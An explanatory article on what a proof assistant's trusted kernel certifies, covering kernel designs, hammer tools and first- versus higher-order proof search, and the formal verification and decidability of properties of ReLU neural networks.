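# Which properties of neural networks and AI-written code can be certified by a proof assistant's trusted kernel

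## Proof assistants, kernels and what a checked theorem establishes

A proof assistant is software in which people, and increasingly AI systems, write proofs that a computer checks step by step. Well-known examples are Lean, Isabelle/HOL, HOL Light and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). Mathematicians use proof assistants for theorems whose proofs are too long for a referee to check with confidence, and engineers use them to show that a compiler or an operating system meets its specification. In each of these programs, a small component called the kernel is the only part that accepts or rejects proofs. Researchers now also apply proof assistants to neural networks and AI-written code, where testing covers only the inputs that someone thought to try.

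A proof that passes such a check is a formal proof, meaning that every step traces back to the axioms of mathematics and the rules of logic. Formal proofs used to take a great deal of labor. The mathematician Thomas Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, and estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that its roughly 500,000 lines took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had produced in 11 days. Nobody is going to read a proof that long, so its value depends almost entirely on what the check establishes.

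### One theorem from text to acceptance

About the smallest theorem one can write in Lean appears in LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The line gives a name, a statement after the colon, and a proof after `:=`. The proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself.

Before the kernel checks any of this, a much larger front end translates it. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the steps. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and macros replace shorthand with more basic notation. Then a component called the elaborator rewrites the result in Lean's core language, where everything is explicit. In this example, the elaborator determines that 1 and 2 are natural numbers rather than real numbers and which addition the plus sign stands for. It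 also expands `rfl` into the reflexivity rule applied to a particular number.

Two expressions then reach the kernel, one for the statement and one for the proof. Lean's logic is a type theory, which means that every expression has a type, much as values do in a programming language. The number 3 has the type "natural number". A statement is itself a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore comes down to checking types. Reflexivity applied to 2 has the type "2 = 2", while the user asked for "1 + 1 = 2", and the kernel has to decide whether these are the same type once it has computed out the definitions. A natural number is either 0 or the successor S(n) of another natural number, and two equations define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). So

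1 + 1 = S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)) = 2.

The types agree and the kernel accepts the theorem. If the statement had been 1 + 1 = 3, the computation would have left S(S(0)) on one side and S(S(S(0))) on the other, and the kernel would have rejected it. (In practice Lean's kernel has a built-in shortcut for numerals and does not count in successors.)

For longer proofs, people rarely write the proof expression themselves. They write a script of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify", "split into cases" or "try this lemma". Each tactic is a program that constructs part of the expression. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) point out in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* that "proof" can therefore mean either the script, which is code that searches for a deduction, or the deduction itself, which they call a proof object or proof term. When an AI system "writes a Lean proof", it normally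 writes a script.

### Two designs for a kernel

The older way of protecting theorems goes back to Robin Milner and a 1970s system, Edinburgh LCF. Milner's early experiments kept running out of memory because they stored whole proofs, so he stored only the theorems and designed the programming language ML to protect them. ML has abstract types, whose values the rest of a program can create and change only through a fixed set of functions. In LCF the protected type is called `thm`, for theorem, and the functions that create its values are the inference rules of the logic. The rule for transitivity, for example, takes a theorem a = b and a theorem b = c and returns the theorem a = c. Given anything else, it returns an error. Paulson and colleagues explain that ML's type checker therefore guarantees that values of type `thm` come only from the rules. To prove 1 + 1 = 2 in such a system, a program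 starts from the defining equations of addition, which are already theorems, fills in numbers and chains the results together with transitivity. The system keeps the final theorem but not the steps used to prove it.

HOL Light and Isabelle follow this design, which allows a very small kernel. According to Hales's *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines of code, with ten inference rules and three axioms. The axioms are that an infinite type exists, that one can choose an element from any nonempty collection, and that functions that agree on every input are equal.

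Rocq and Lean keep the proof as a complete term. Their tactics build the term, and the kernel, which is a type checker, checks it, as with the small theorem above. The Rocq manual calls the principle behind this design the de Bruijn criterion, which requires the checker to be small and clearly bounded, however complicated the rest of the system is.

According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a separate program can check an exported proof term on another machine and at a later date, which is valuable now that very large AI-generated proofs are appearing. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark, listed 36 checkers for Lean proofs, some of them variants of one another, in languages including Rust, Haskell and COBOL. Lean's official kernel needed about 34 minutes of processor time to recheck Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, which holds nearly 300,000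 theorems. The fastest alternative needed about one minute. Whether this rechecking improves reliability is disputed. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, regards stored proofs as a useless burden that has made kernels larger.

In both designs, finding a proof can take any amount of ingenuity, luck or computing power, and the software that searches for it can be full of errors, because a wrong proof fails the check. LCF already worked this way. An LCF tactic takes a goal and returns smaller goals, together with a function that is supposed to turn proofs of the smaller goals into a proof of the original one. Nothing guarantees that this function works, but if it fails, the user only loses some time and LCF creates no theorem.

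*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel for people who want to write their own checker, describes a more extreme case. Aesop, a proof-search tool for Lean, uses for convenience a data type that Lean's kernel would reject. Its developers marked the type "unsafe", which bars it from appearing in any proof. Aesop still produces proofs that the kernel accepts, because the kernel checks only the finished proofs. The same argument applies when a language model produces the proofs, and one need not know how the model works or whether it understands the theorem. The argument does not cover code that tampers with the software around the kernel.

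### When running a program counts as a proof

The kernel proved 1 + 1 = 2 by computing. It can also prove the results of much larger computations this way, and most of the work on neural networks depends on this ability in some form.

Suppose someone wants to prove that 97 is prime. One way is to write out, for each smaller number from 2 upwards, a proof that it does not divide 97. The other way is to write a small program inside the logic, call it `check`, that tries all these divisions and returns true or false. The author then proves one general theorem about the program:

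for every n, if check(n) = true, then n is prime.

This proof takes some effort, but it only has to be done once. For 97, the kernel now only has to confirm that check(97) = true, which it does by evaluating the left side to true. The equation then holds by reflexivity, as before, and the conclusion follows from the general theorem. The author can prove the same result for 101 by changing one number.

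Lean's `decide` tactic proves a statement by evaluating a decision procedure, a function that returns either a proof of the statement or a proof of its negation. If the result is a proof of the statement, the theorem is proved. The tactic's documentation, included in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, has 2 + 2 ≠ 5 among its examples. Evaluation can get stuck, for instance when Lean needs a separate termination proof to justify the procedure's recursion, because Lean then has to evaluate that proof too.

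A kernel evaluates definitions far more slowly than a processor runs compiled code, so a check that involves millions of multiplications may be infeasible. Lean therefore offers compiled evaluation, in which machine code computes the result and the kernel accepts it without checking it, so the compiler must also be correct. HOL Light and Isabelle build less into the kernel. As Paulson describes it, they do arithmetic symbolically on binary numerals, using rules derived from the basic axioms, and every step passes through the protected inference functions.

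### A neural network as a mathematical object

Once training has ended, the simplest kind of neural network is a function with fixed numbers in it. It takes a list of numbers and passes it through layers of two alternating kinds. A linear layer has a matrix of weights W and a list of biases b, and its i-th output is

b_i + Σ_j W_ij x_j.

An activation layer applies the same function to each number separately. The most common in verification work is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one hidden layer is the function f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Larger networks have more layers and far more weights, but they are no harder to define. A logic that can define matrices and functions can define f, and a theorem can refer to f just as it can refer to the number 2.

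Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023), in *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, carried this out for Rocq under its old name. Their example network has two inputs, one linear layer and one ReLU layer. The weights are 2.7 and 0 in the first row and 1 and 0.01 in the second, and the biases are 1 and 0.25. Written out, the network is

f(x₁, x₂) = ( max(0, 2.7x₁ + 1), max(0, x₁ + 0.01x₂ + 0.25) ).

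For the input (−1, 0) both expressions inside the maximum are negative, and the network returns (0, 0).

Much of Aleksandrov and Völlinger's work goes into a second description of the same function. ReLU has two straight pieces, the constant 0 for z ≤ 0 and z itself for z ≥ 0. Both pieces include the point z = 0, so Rocq requires a proof that they agree there. Aleksandrov and Völlinger represent such a function as a finite list of regions, each defined by linear inequalities, with one matrix and one vector of constants per region. They prove that composing two such functions gives another, and use this to build a transformation, also proved correct, that turns a whole network into a single list of regions. The example has four regions, because each of its two neurons is either on or off. A layer of n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ regions, which is one reason exact methods scale poorly.

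The list turns questions about the network into questions about linear inequalities. One example is the claim that the first output never exceeds 3.7 when x₁ is between 0 and 1. When the first neuron is off, the output is 0, so the claim holds. When it is on, the output is 2.7x₁ + 1, which is at most 3.7 because x₁ is at most 1. Rocq's `lra` tactic proves linear inequalities of this kind automatically, and the kernel checks the resulting proof term.

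*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) does something similar in Lean on a larger scale, for networks that include the attention layers of language models. It makes the dimensions of each layer part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers do not fit together. It also leaves open what kind of number the weights are, so one definition of a linear layer can stand for exact real arithmetic, the 32-bit arithmetic of actual hardware, or intervals that enclose the possible values. Here too, outside tools can do the search, and Lean checks their results against the definition of the network.

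Developers train networks in software such as PyTorch, and a converter copies the weights and layer structure into the proof assistant. The kernel can confirm that a theorem holds for the network it was given, but not that this is the same network running in, for example, a car.

### What acceptance rests on

A kernel's acceptance of a proof is a fact about one run of a program. Concluding from it that the theorem is true and means what the reader takes it to mean requires several further assumptions. The things that must be right for that conclusion to hold make up the trusted base.

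1. The logic is consistent, which is to say that its rules cannot prove a falsehood. Nobody can show this from nothing, but one logic can vouch for another. Hales sketches the standard argument for HOL: interpret every type as a set, verify that the three axioms are true under this reading and that the ten rules lead only from truths to truths, and conclude that HOL is consistent if ordinary set theory is. For type theories of Lean's family the corresponding argument needs set theory plus some additional axioms about very large infinite sets.

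2. The kernel implements that logic correctly. A defect that lets a false theorem through is a soundness bug, and kernels have had them.

3. The axioms are acceptable. Lean has three standard ones. The first makes logically equivalent statements equal, the second is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third governs what happens when one treats related objects as identical. An author can add others, true or false, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends.

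4. The software and hardware around the kernel behave. This includes the compiler that built the kernel, the operating system and the memory chips. Hales notes that stray particles flip bits in memory at a rate that depends, among other things, on the height above sea level.

5. The statement says what its reader thinks it says. The Lean Language Reference separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means, and Lean can answer only the first. Even honest statements can surprise: in Lean 1/0 equals 0, a convention that spares users from proving at every division that the denominator is not zero. A reader who does not know the convention can misread a correct theorem about a formula with a division in it, and no recheck by any number of kernels will bring the misreading to light.

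## First-order and higher-order steps in a proof

A kernel can only check a proof that a person or a tool has already found. For decades, automatic tools have found many proof steps within seconds and without help, while other steps needed an idea from a person. This division closely but not exactly matches the old distinction in logic between first-order and higher-order.

### The two logics

First-order logic has terms, which denote individual objects such as numbers, and formulas, which are true or false. A term is a variable, a constant or a function applied to other terms, such as z · y. A predicate such as "divides" turns terms into a formula, and "and", "or", "not", "implies" and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists") turn formulas into larger ones. The quantifiers range only over individual objects. A small example is

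∀x, y, z. (x divides y) → (x divides z · y).

In higher-order logic, quantifiers may also range over functions and predicates, and a function may take another function as its argument. The principle of induction for natural numbers is a higher-order statement, because it begins with "for all predicates P":

∀P. ( P(0) ∧ ∀n. (P(n) → P(n + 1)) ) → ∀n. P(n).

The symbol λ is used to define functions and predicates without naming them. For example, λn. n + 1 is the function that adds one. Isabelle and HOL Light use higher-order logic, and the type theories of Lean and Rocq allow the same kinds of quantification and more.

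A statement is valid if it is true whatever its symbols stand for. First-order logic has complete proof procedures, which find a proof of every valid statement given enough time. One of them, resolution, introduced by Alan Robinson in 1965, assumes that the goal is false and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. *Mechanical Mathematicians*, a survey by the developers of the automatic prover Zipperposition, explains that the guarantee covers only valid statements. On other inputs the search may run forever, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can recognize all such cases.

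*First-Order Proof Tactics in Higher-Order Logic Theorem Provers* (Hurd, 2003) uses the divisibility statement above to show how such a search works. Suppose the statement is false. Then there are numbers a, b and c such that a divides b but not c · b. By the definition of "divides", b = d · a for some d. Then c · b = c · (d · a) = (c · d) · a, so a divides c · b, which is a contradiction. Every step substitutes one individual object for another, and a prover can find the substitutions by matching formulas against each other.

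Higher-order logic has no complete proof procedure under its standard reading, in which "for all predicates" means every predicate on the objects in question, whether or not anyone can define it. A few higher-order axioms, chiefly induction, are enough to ensure that every structure satisfying them is a copy of the natural numbers. If A stands for these axioms and S is any statement of arithmetic, then "A implies S" is valid exactly when S is true of the natural numbers. A complete procedure would therefore list all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, which is impossible by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

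The logician Leon Henkin proposed a weaker reading. In a Henkin model, the quantifiers may range over a smaller collection of functions and predicates, as long as it contains everything definable in the logic. This admits more models, so fewer statements are true in all of them, and these are exactly the ones that the usual rules of higher-order logic prove. *Mechanical Mathematicians* can describe Zipperposition's search method as complete in this sense. Henkin's reading makes the two logics less distinct, because predicates become another sort of individual and higher-order logic becomes a first-order theory with extra axioms. Gödel's unprovable truths remain, as they do in first-order arithmetic.

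Under either reading, higher-order steps are harder to search for than first-order ones. Provers choose what to substitute for variables by unification, which looks for values that make two expressions identical. For first-order expressions, an algorithm can always decide whether a solution exists and, if so, return a single most general one. In higher-order expressions, the unknown can be a function. For example, y(f(a)) equals f(y(a)) if y returns its input unchanged, applies f once, applies f twice, and so on. No single solution covers this infinite list, and no algorithm can decide for higher-order expressions in general whether a solution exists.

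### Hurd's observation

To verify a system in a proof assistant, a user starts with a large goal, for instance that a program never reaches an error state, and breaks it into smaller ones. According to Joe Hurd's abstract in Benzmüller, Harrison and Schürmann's workshop volume *Empirically Successful Automated Reasoning in Higher-Order Logic (ESHOL)* (2005), the initial goal generally needs some higher-order reasoning, typically an induction, while many of the subgoals need only first-order reasoning, which standard provers handle efficiently. A higher-order step in this sense is one that quantifies over or has to supply a function, set or predicate. Hurd's earlier paper reports that building the standard theories of HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, relied on a first-order prover for 1,726 subgoals.

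*Hammering Higher Order Set Theory* (Brown, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, a proof that xᵐ · xⁿ = xᵐ⁺ⁿ for every natural number n. The original proof took 29 lines. The new one takes six, because a person applies induction on n and automatic provers do the rest. For n = 0, the prover must show that xᵐ · 1 = xᵐ. For the induction step, it assumes xᵐ · xⁿ = xᵐ⁺ⁿ and must show that xᵐ · (x · xⁿ) = x · xᵐ⁺ⁿ, which requires regrouping and swapping factors. In Benzmüller and colleagues' volume, Michael Beeson describes a similar proof that no power of a nonzero element is zero in a number system where products of nonzero elements are never zero. The first-order prover Otter found the proof once Beeson had written out the particular instance of induction.

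### How Sledgehammer works

Sledgehammer connects Isabelle to outside provers, and similar tools for other proof assistants are called hammers. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow, 2025) describes Sledgehammer's parts.

Sledgehammer first selects facts, because Isabelle may have many thousands of lemmas loaded and outside provers can handle only hundreds. One of its filters favors lemmas that share many symbols with the goal and contain few others. The filter then adds the chosen lemmas' symbols to those from the goal and repeats the selection.

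Next comes the translation into the simpler logics of the provers. Desharnais, Vukmirović and colleagues (2022), in *Seventeen Provers Under the Hammer*, illustrate it with a lemma about lists:

filter P (filter Q xs) = filter (λx. Q x ∧ P x) xs.

Filtering a list by Q and then by P gives the same list as filtering it once for elements that satisfy both. First-order logic has no λ, so the translation builds the combined predicate from fixed functions called combinators. The combinator B chains two functions, so that B(f, g) applied to x is f(g(x)), and S(f, g) applied to x is f(x) applied to g(x). If the function conj represents "and", the predicate becomes S(B(conj, Q), P). This is correct, but a prover needs several extra steps to interpret it. Newer provers such as Zipperposition accept λ directly.

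Sledgehammer then runs several provers in parallel. If one finds a proof, Sledgehammer reruns that prover with fewer and fewer facts to see which are necessary. In an example by Bartl and colleagues, the filter selects 512 facts, the prover E uses three of them, and two are enough.

Finally, Sledgehammer rebuilds the proof inside Isabelle, usually after discarding the one it received. Lawrence Paulson, who started the project, recalls in *Sledgehammer: some history, some tips* that translating the outside proofs step by step "defeated us". His team instead imported Metis, a weaker prover that Hurd had designed for use inside proof assistants. Metis gets only the few facts that the outside proof used and searches again from the beginning, so the outside prover serves only to establish that a proof exists and which facts it needs. Isabelle's kernel checks each step of the proof Metis finds,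 which is why Sledgehammer's output "does not need to be trusted", as Paulson wrote in *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer*.

Hurd's 2003 paper describes a case where this caution was necessary. Leaving out type information reduces the median size of the translated problems from 701 symbols to 146. Without types, however, one can define a predicate R that holds of exactly those predicates that do not hold of themselves. R(R) is then equivalent to its own negation, and a prover can derive anything from that contradiction. HOL4 replays every first-order proof through its own inference rules. A proof that relies on the contradiction fails at this step, and the tool tries again with types included. This happened with fewer than 1% of the subgoals.

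### Success rates

Böhme and Nipkow's *Sledgehammer: Judgement Day* (2010) reported the first large test of the tool. They ran three provers, E, SPASS and Vampire, on 1,240 goals from seven Isabelle theories. Together the provers proved about half. Desharnais and colleagues say that this surprised most Isabelle users, few of whom used Sledgehammer at the time, and that a large majority have since adopted it.

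Desharnais and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022 with 17 provers and 5,000 goals from 50 Isabelle developments. Zipperposition, which two of the study's four authors help develop, came first among the higher-order provers, and E came second. The study does not measure how well the provers would work for an Isabelle user, because it uses a basic fact filter and does not rebuild the proofs in Isabelle.

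Bartl and colleagues did rebuild the proofs, in a test of E, Vampire and Zipperposition on 5,000 goals drawn at random from the same 50 developments. The provers found proofs for 3,373 goals (67%), and Metis rebuilt 92.7% of these proofs directly. Two fallback methods raised the total to 3,209 kernel-checked proofs, or 64% of all goals. Normal use should give somewhat better results, because the test left out a class of provers with built-in arithmetic and allowed only Metis for rebuilding. Sledgehammer took about 34 seconds on average to produce a one-line proof, which Isabelle could rerun in about 0.2 seconds.

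Brown and colleagues measured their rates in a different proof assistant, Megalodon, on a development of 999 theorems that includes the irrationality of √2. The provers proved 82% of 41,738 subgoals when given only the facts used in the original proof, and 59.5% of 51,243 when they had to choose from everything proved earlier. Many of the subgoals overlap, because a line with three commands yields three subgoals. Megalodon also accepts the provers' results without rebuilding their proofs.

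The goals in all these tests come from finished developments, in which people had already chosen the definitions, the lemmas and most of the inductions. The rates therefore measure how much of the remaining work the tools can do, not how often they would prove such theorems from scratch.

### Why the translation loses induction

One can translate the induction principle like any other fact. The predicate P becomes an ordinary variable, and P(0) becomes something like app(P, 0), where app stands for "apply". To prove xᵐ · xⁿ = xᵐ⁺ⁿ with this principle, the prover has to substitute λn. (xᵐ · xⁿ = xᵐ⁺ⁿ) for P. After translation, this predicate is a nested expression built from combinators and the symbols for equality, multiplication and powers. The expression appears nowhere in the problem, so matching will not produce it, and the prover would have to find it among infinitely many possible combinations.

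In *Towards Strong Higher-Order Automation for Fast Interactive Verification*, Blanchette, Fontaine and colleagues (2017) name induction as one of the main reasons Sledgehammer fails on goals that look trivial. CVC4 was then the only leading first-order prover to support a form of induction, for data types such as lists. Native higher-order provers can express the induction principle without encoding it, but *Mechanical Mathematicians* notes that little work had gone into automating its use.

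First-order arithmetic avoids the quantifier over P by having infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula. Somebody must still pick the right axiom, as Beeson did for Otter.

### Cases that test the distinction

Whether "for all functions" makes a problem harder depends on where the phrase stands. In a goal it is harmless. The proof begins "let f be any function", and from then on f is a symbol about which nothing is known, which first-order provers handle easily. In a fact that the proof wants to use, such as the induction principle, the same phrase obliges someone to choose a function or predicate. (Claims about a fixed network on a set of inputs usually quantify over numbers only.)

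A puzzle from Blanchette's talk *So what are hammers (and counterexample generators) good for?* shows that a goal of the harmless kind can still have a proof with a higher-order step. The claim is that no function f from real numbers to real numbers satisfies f(x + y²) − f(x) ≥ y for all x and y. The proof in the talk first establishes something the puzzle does not mention:

f(x + n · y²) − f(x) ≥ n · y for every natural number n.

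This follows by induction on n, since each further step of y² raises f by at least y. Taking y = 1/k and n = k² gives f(x + 1) − f(x) ≥ k for every positive whole number k, which is impossible because the left side is a fixed number. The hard part is thinking of the statement about n.

A first-order prover can sometimes make a higher-order substitution that a higher-order prover misses. Brown and Urban (2016), in *Extracting Higher-Order Goals from the Mizar Mathematical Library*, tested two higher-order provers, LEO-II and Satallax, on theorems from the proof assistant Mizar. One theorem states that for every nonempty set A and predicate P, some subset of A contains exactly the elements of A that satisfy P. It follows from a more general principle about any set X and predicate Q by substituting A for X and P for Q. Substituting P for Q is a higher-order step, although P already occurs in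 the goal. LEO-II translated the problem and passed it to E, a first-order prover, which made the substitution. Satallax, which works directly on the higher-order form, found no proof within five minutes.

Neither prover could prove a related theorem that required inventing a predicate. The task was to derive that general principle from another axiom of set theory, and the derivation requires a relation between x and y that holds when x = y and P(y). The human proof in Mizar starts by defining this relation. Across the library, the two provers together proved 60% of 10,192 single steps that apply such a principle, but only 13% of 610 theorems whose complete proofs include at least one such step. The complete proofs are also longer, so the need to invent predicates does not explain the whole gap.

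Search can sometimes find small inventions. Cantor's theorem states that no function f from a set to its subsets reaches every subset. The proof constructs the subset of elements x that do not belong to f(x), which f misses. *Mechanical Mathematicians* reports that higher-order provers prove the theorem automatically.

With induction, choosing the variable is often not enough. Nagashima (2020), in *Faster Smarter Induction in Isabelle/HOL with SeLFiE*, discusses a function itrev that reverses a list by moving its elements one at a time onto a second list:

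itrev [] ys = ys
itrev (x # xs) ys = itrev xs (x # ys)

Here [] is the empty list, and x # xs is the list xs with x in front. The claim is that itrev xs ys equals the ordinary reversal of xs followed by ys. Induction on xs with ys fixed fails, because the induction step changes the second argument from ys to x # ys and the assumption covers only ys. The induction works for a stronger statement, that the equation holds for every ys. The assumption then also covers x # ys, and Isabelle finishes the proof automatically.

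Proofs about systems that run indefinitely have the same form. They need an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The property people care about is often too weak for every step to preserve it, so the proof needs a stronger one. For a car steered by a neural network, for example, someone has to find a set of positions and speeds that the car never leaves.

### Finding a step and checking it

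Proof assistants certify higher-order steps as reliably as first-order ones, because the distinction concerns who or what finds a proof. In Lean, for example, the induction rule for natural numbers takes a predicate P, a proof of P(0), and a proof that P(n) implies P(n + 1) for every n, and returns a proof of P(n) for every n. The kernel checks the types of these inputs as it does in any other step, regardless of where P came from.

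AI provers have changed who finds the higher-order step. In 2020, Nagashima wrote that machine learning had made progress only in choosing which tactic to run, and that choosing the expressions to give to a tactic remained an open problem. He also quoted a 2005 prediction that "spectacular breakthroughs" in automating induction were unrealistic. Language models write scripts in the proof assistant's own language, so they can use the induction principle directly, without translation. They can state a stronger lemma or define a new set, as a person would.

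In September 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is first-order, since it concerns only whole numbers, but the known proof uses modular forms, which are functions on complex numbers, and has to show that a suitable one exists for every curve of a certain kind. Writing such a proof in Lean requires supplying functions, sets and induction statements throughout. A step is therefore no longer beyond automatic tools merely because it is higher-order. However, mathematicians had published the main ideas in the 1990s, so the AI did not have to invent them. A newly written program or controller has no published argument, and a model has to work out the invariant from the code or the equations.

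## Properties of one fixed network over a set of inputs

A fixed-network property is a statement about how one trained network behaves on every input in some set, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. Many useful statements about neural networks are of this kind and need no invariant. For ReLU networks, the standard fixed-network properties are first-order, and an algorithm can in principle settle each of them, though it may take a very long time.

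### The standard properties

Let f be the function that the network computes and R a set of inputs, usually a box that gives each input a lower and an upper limit. An output range property limits the output on R:

∀x ∈ R. f(x) ≤ c.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use a slightly more general version for a car that a neural network steers along a straight road in a crosswind. The network receives the latest sensor reading of the car's position, x₀, and the one before it, x₁, and returns a change in velocity. The requirement is that

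|f(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25 whenever |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25.

The output must stay within 1.25 of x₁ − 2x₀. Whether this keeps the car on the road depends on the whole system.

Robustness concerns classifiers, which have one output for each class and choose the class with the largest output. Suppose the network assigns the input a to class k. It is robust around a with radius ε if

∀x. ( |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for every i ) → ( f_k(x) > f_j(x) for every j ≠ k ).

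If a is a photograph of a stop sign, robustness at a means that no change of at most ε per pixel can alter the classification. Robustness does not imply that the classification is correct, since a network that labels every image a cat is robust on every input.

Global robustness requires that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class. Almost no useful classifier satisfies this, because if a connected region contains inputs of two classes, inputs on opposite sides of the boundary between them can be arbitrarily close. Global definitions therefore usually apply only to inputs that the network classifies with confidence.

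Monotonicity means that raising one input while holding the others fixed never lowers the output. A bank might require it of a credit score as income rises:

∀x, x′. ( xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ i ) → f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a fairness property of the same form, which requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, receive the same decision. This version of individual fairness is fairly weak, because a network can satisfy it and still disadvantage an ethnic group by relying on postcodes.

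Monotonicity and fairness are properties of two runs of one network, so no single run can reveal a violation. A formula for either property only has to include the network twice. A formula can also compare two different networks, such as Bollig's example of a large network and a much smaller replacement that should choose the same class on every input in R.

### From a network to linear inequalities

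Linear real arithmetic is a first-order language about real numbers. Its basic formulas are inequalities such as 2.7x + 1 ≤ y, in which constants may multiply variables but variables may not multiply each other.

Bollig translates ReLU networks into this language. A linear layer is already a list of suitable equations, because its weights are constants. A neuron y = ReLU(z) becomes

(z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ y = z).

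The translation introduces a variable for every intermediate value in the network and joins all these formulas with "and". Each property above then becomes a formula of linear real arithmetic whose quantifiers all range over numbers, with the equations replacing the function f.

The formula is not much larger than the network because it contains only one "or" per neuron. Whoever proves it has to deal with the combinations of these alternatives, which Aleksandrov and Völlinger's list of regions writes out explicitly.

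### An example with two ReLUs

Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

The claim is that y ≤ 1 for all these inputs.

The method that takes the least computation is to propagate intervals through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for h₂, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because interval arithmetic bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, although they can never both be positive.

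A case split fixes this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1 because x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0. If x₁ < x₂, the same argument works with the inputs swapped. Each case leaves only linear inequalities, which proof assistants can handle automatically, and the inequalities used in each case can serve as a certificate.

Here the sign of x₁ − x₂ determines the case for both neurons, so two cases are enough instead of four. In larger networks the number of cases can grow exponentially, so much of the work on network verifiers goes into avoiding case splits.

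One way to avoid them is to keep each bound as a linear expression in the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, the straight line through its two end points. This gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2.

Adding the two bounds cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1 without any split. George and colleagues implement both interval bounds and these affine bounds in Lean. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs accumulate, and the bounds alone may be too loose to prove the property. Daggitt and colleagues describe how network verifiers then combine linear constraints with branch-and-bound, splitting a case only when its bounds fail to decide it.

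### Why an algorithm can always decide ReLU networks

Linear real arithmetic is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given closed formula is true. Bollig's proof uses automata, machines with finitely many states, that read infinite strings of binary digits. Each string encodes a real number, and an automaton can read several strings in parallel. It can check an addition column by column while tracking the carry. Standard constructions handle "or", "not" and "there exists", so every formula yields an automaton that accepts exactly the numbers that make the formula true. An algorithm can then determine whether an automaton accepts anything.

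This covers more than the standard properties. One example is surjectivity, which means that for every output there is an input that produces it. Alternating "for every" and "there is" causes no difficulty in principle. Alfred Tarski showed that even formulas that multiply variables together remain decidable, so one could also state properties that involve areas or energies.

### How hard the decision is

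In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues stated that deciding whether some input in R violates a given property is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is in NP, so every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is also NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The result is correct, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and closed them.

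To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a violating input, running the network on it and checking the output. But the guess is a list of real numbers, and they did not rule out that every violating input has an enormously long description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active. This makes the network linear, so finding a violating input becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it also has one of moderate length, which supplies the missing bound. The problem is also easy for networks with a small, fixed number of ReLUs, because an algorithm can try every combination of active and inactive ReLUs.

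For NP-hardness, the proof translates 3-SAT into questions about networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the network can evaluate this clause as

1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂).

The result is 0 if x₁ = x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, and 1 otherwise, because only that assignment violates the clause. The network adds the results of m clauses, so the sum equals m exactly when all of them hold.

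The inputs of a network can also be fractions, so the construction has to force them to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small number ε, and claimed that its value lies between 0 and ε only for x near 0 or 1. At x = ½ both terms are 0, so the test lets ½ through. Katz and colleagues repaired this in a later version. Sälzer and Lange replace it with

ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½,

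which is 0 at 0 and 1 and nowhere else. Apart from the final −½, this is the two-neuron network from the example with x₂ set to ½.

The hardness holds even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove it for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

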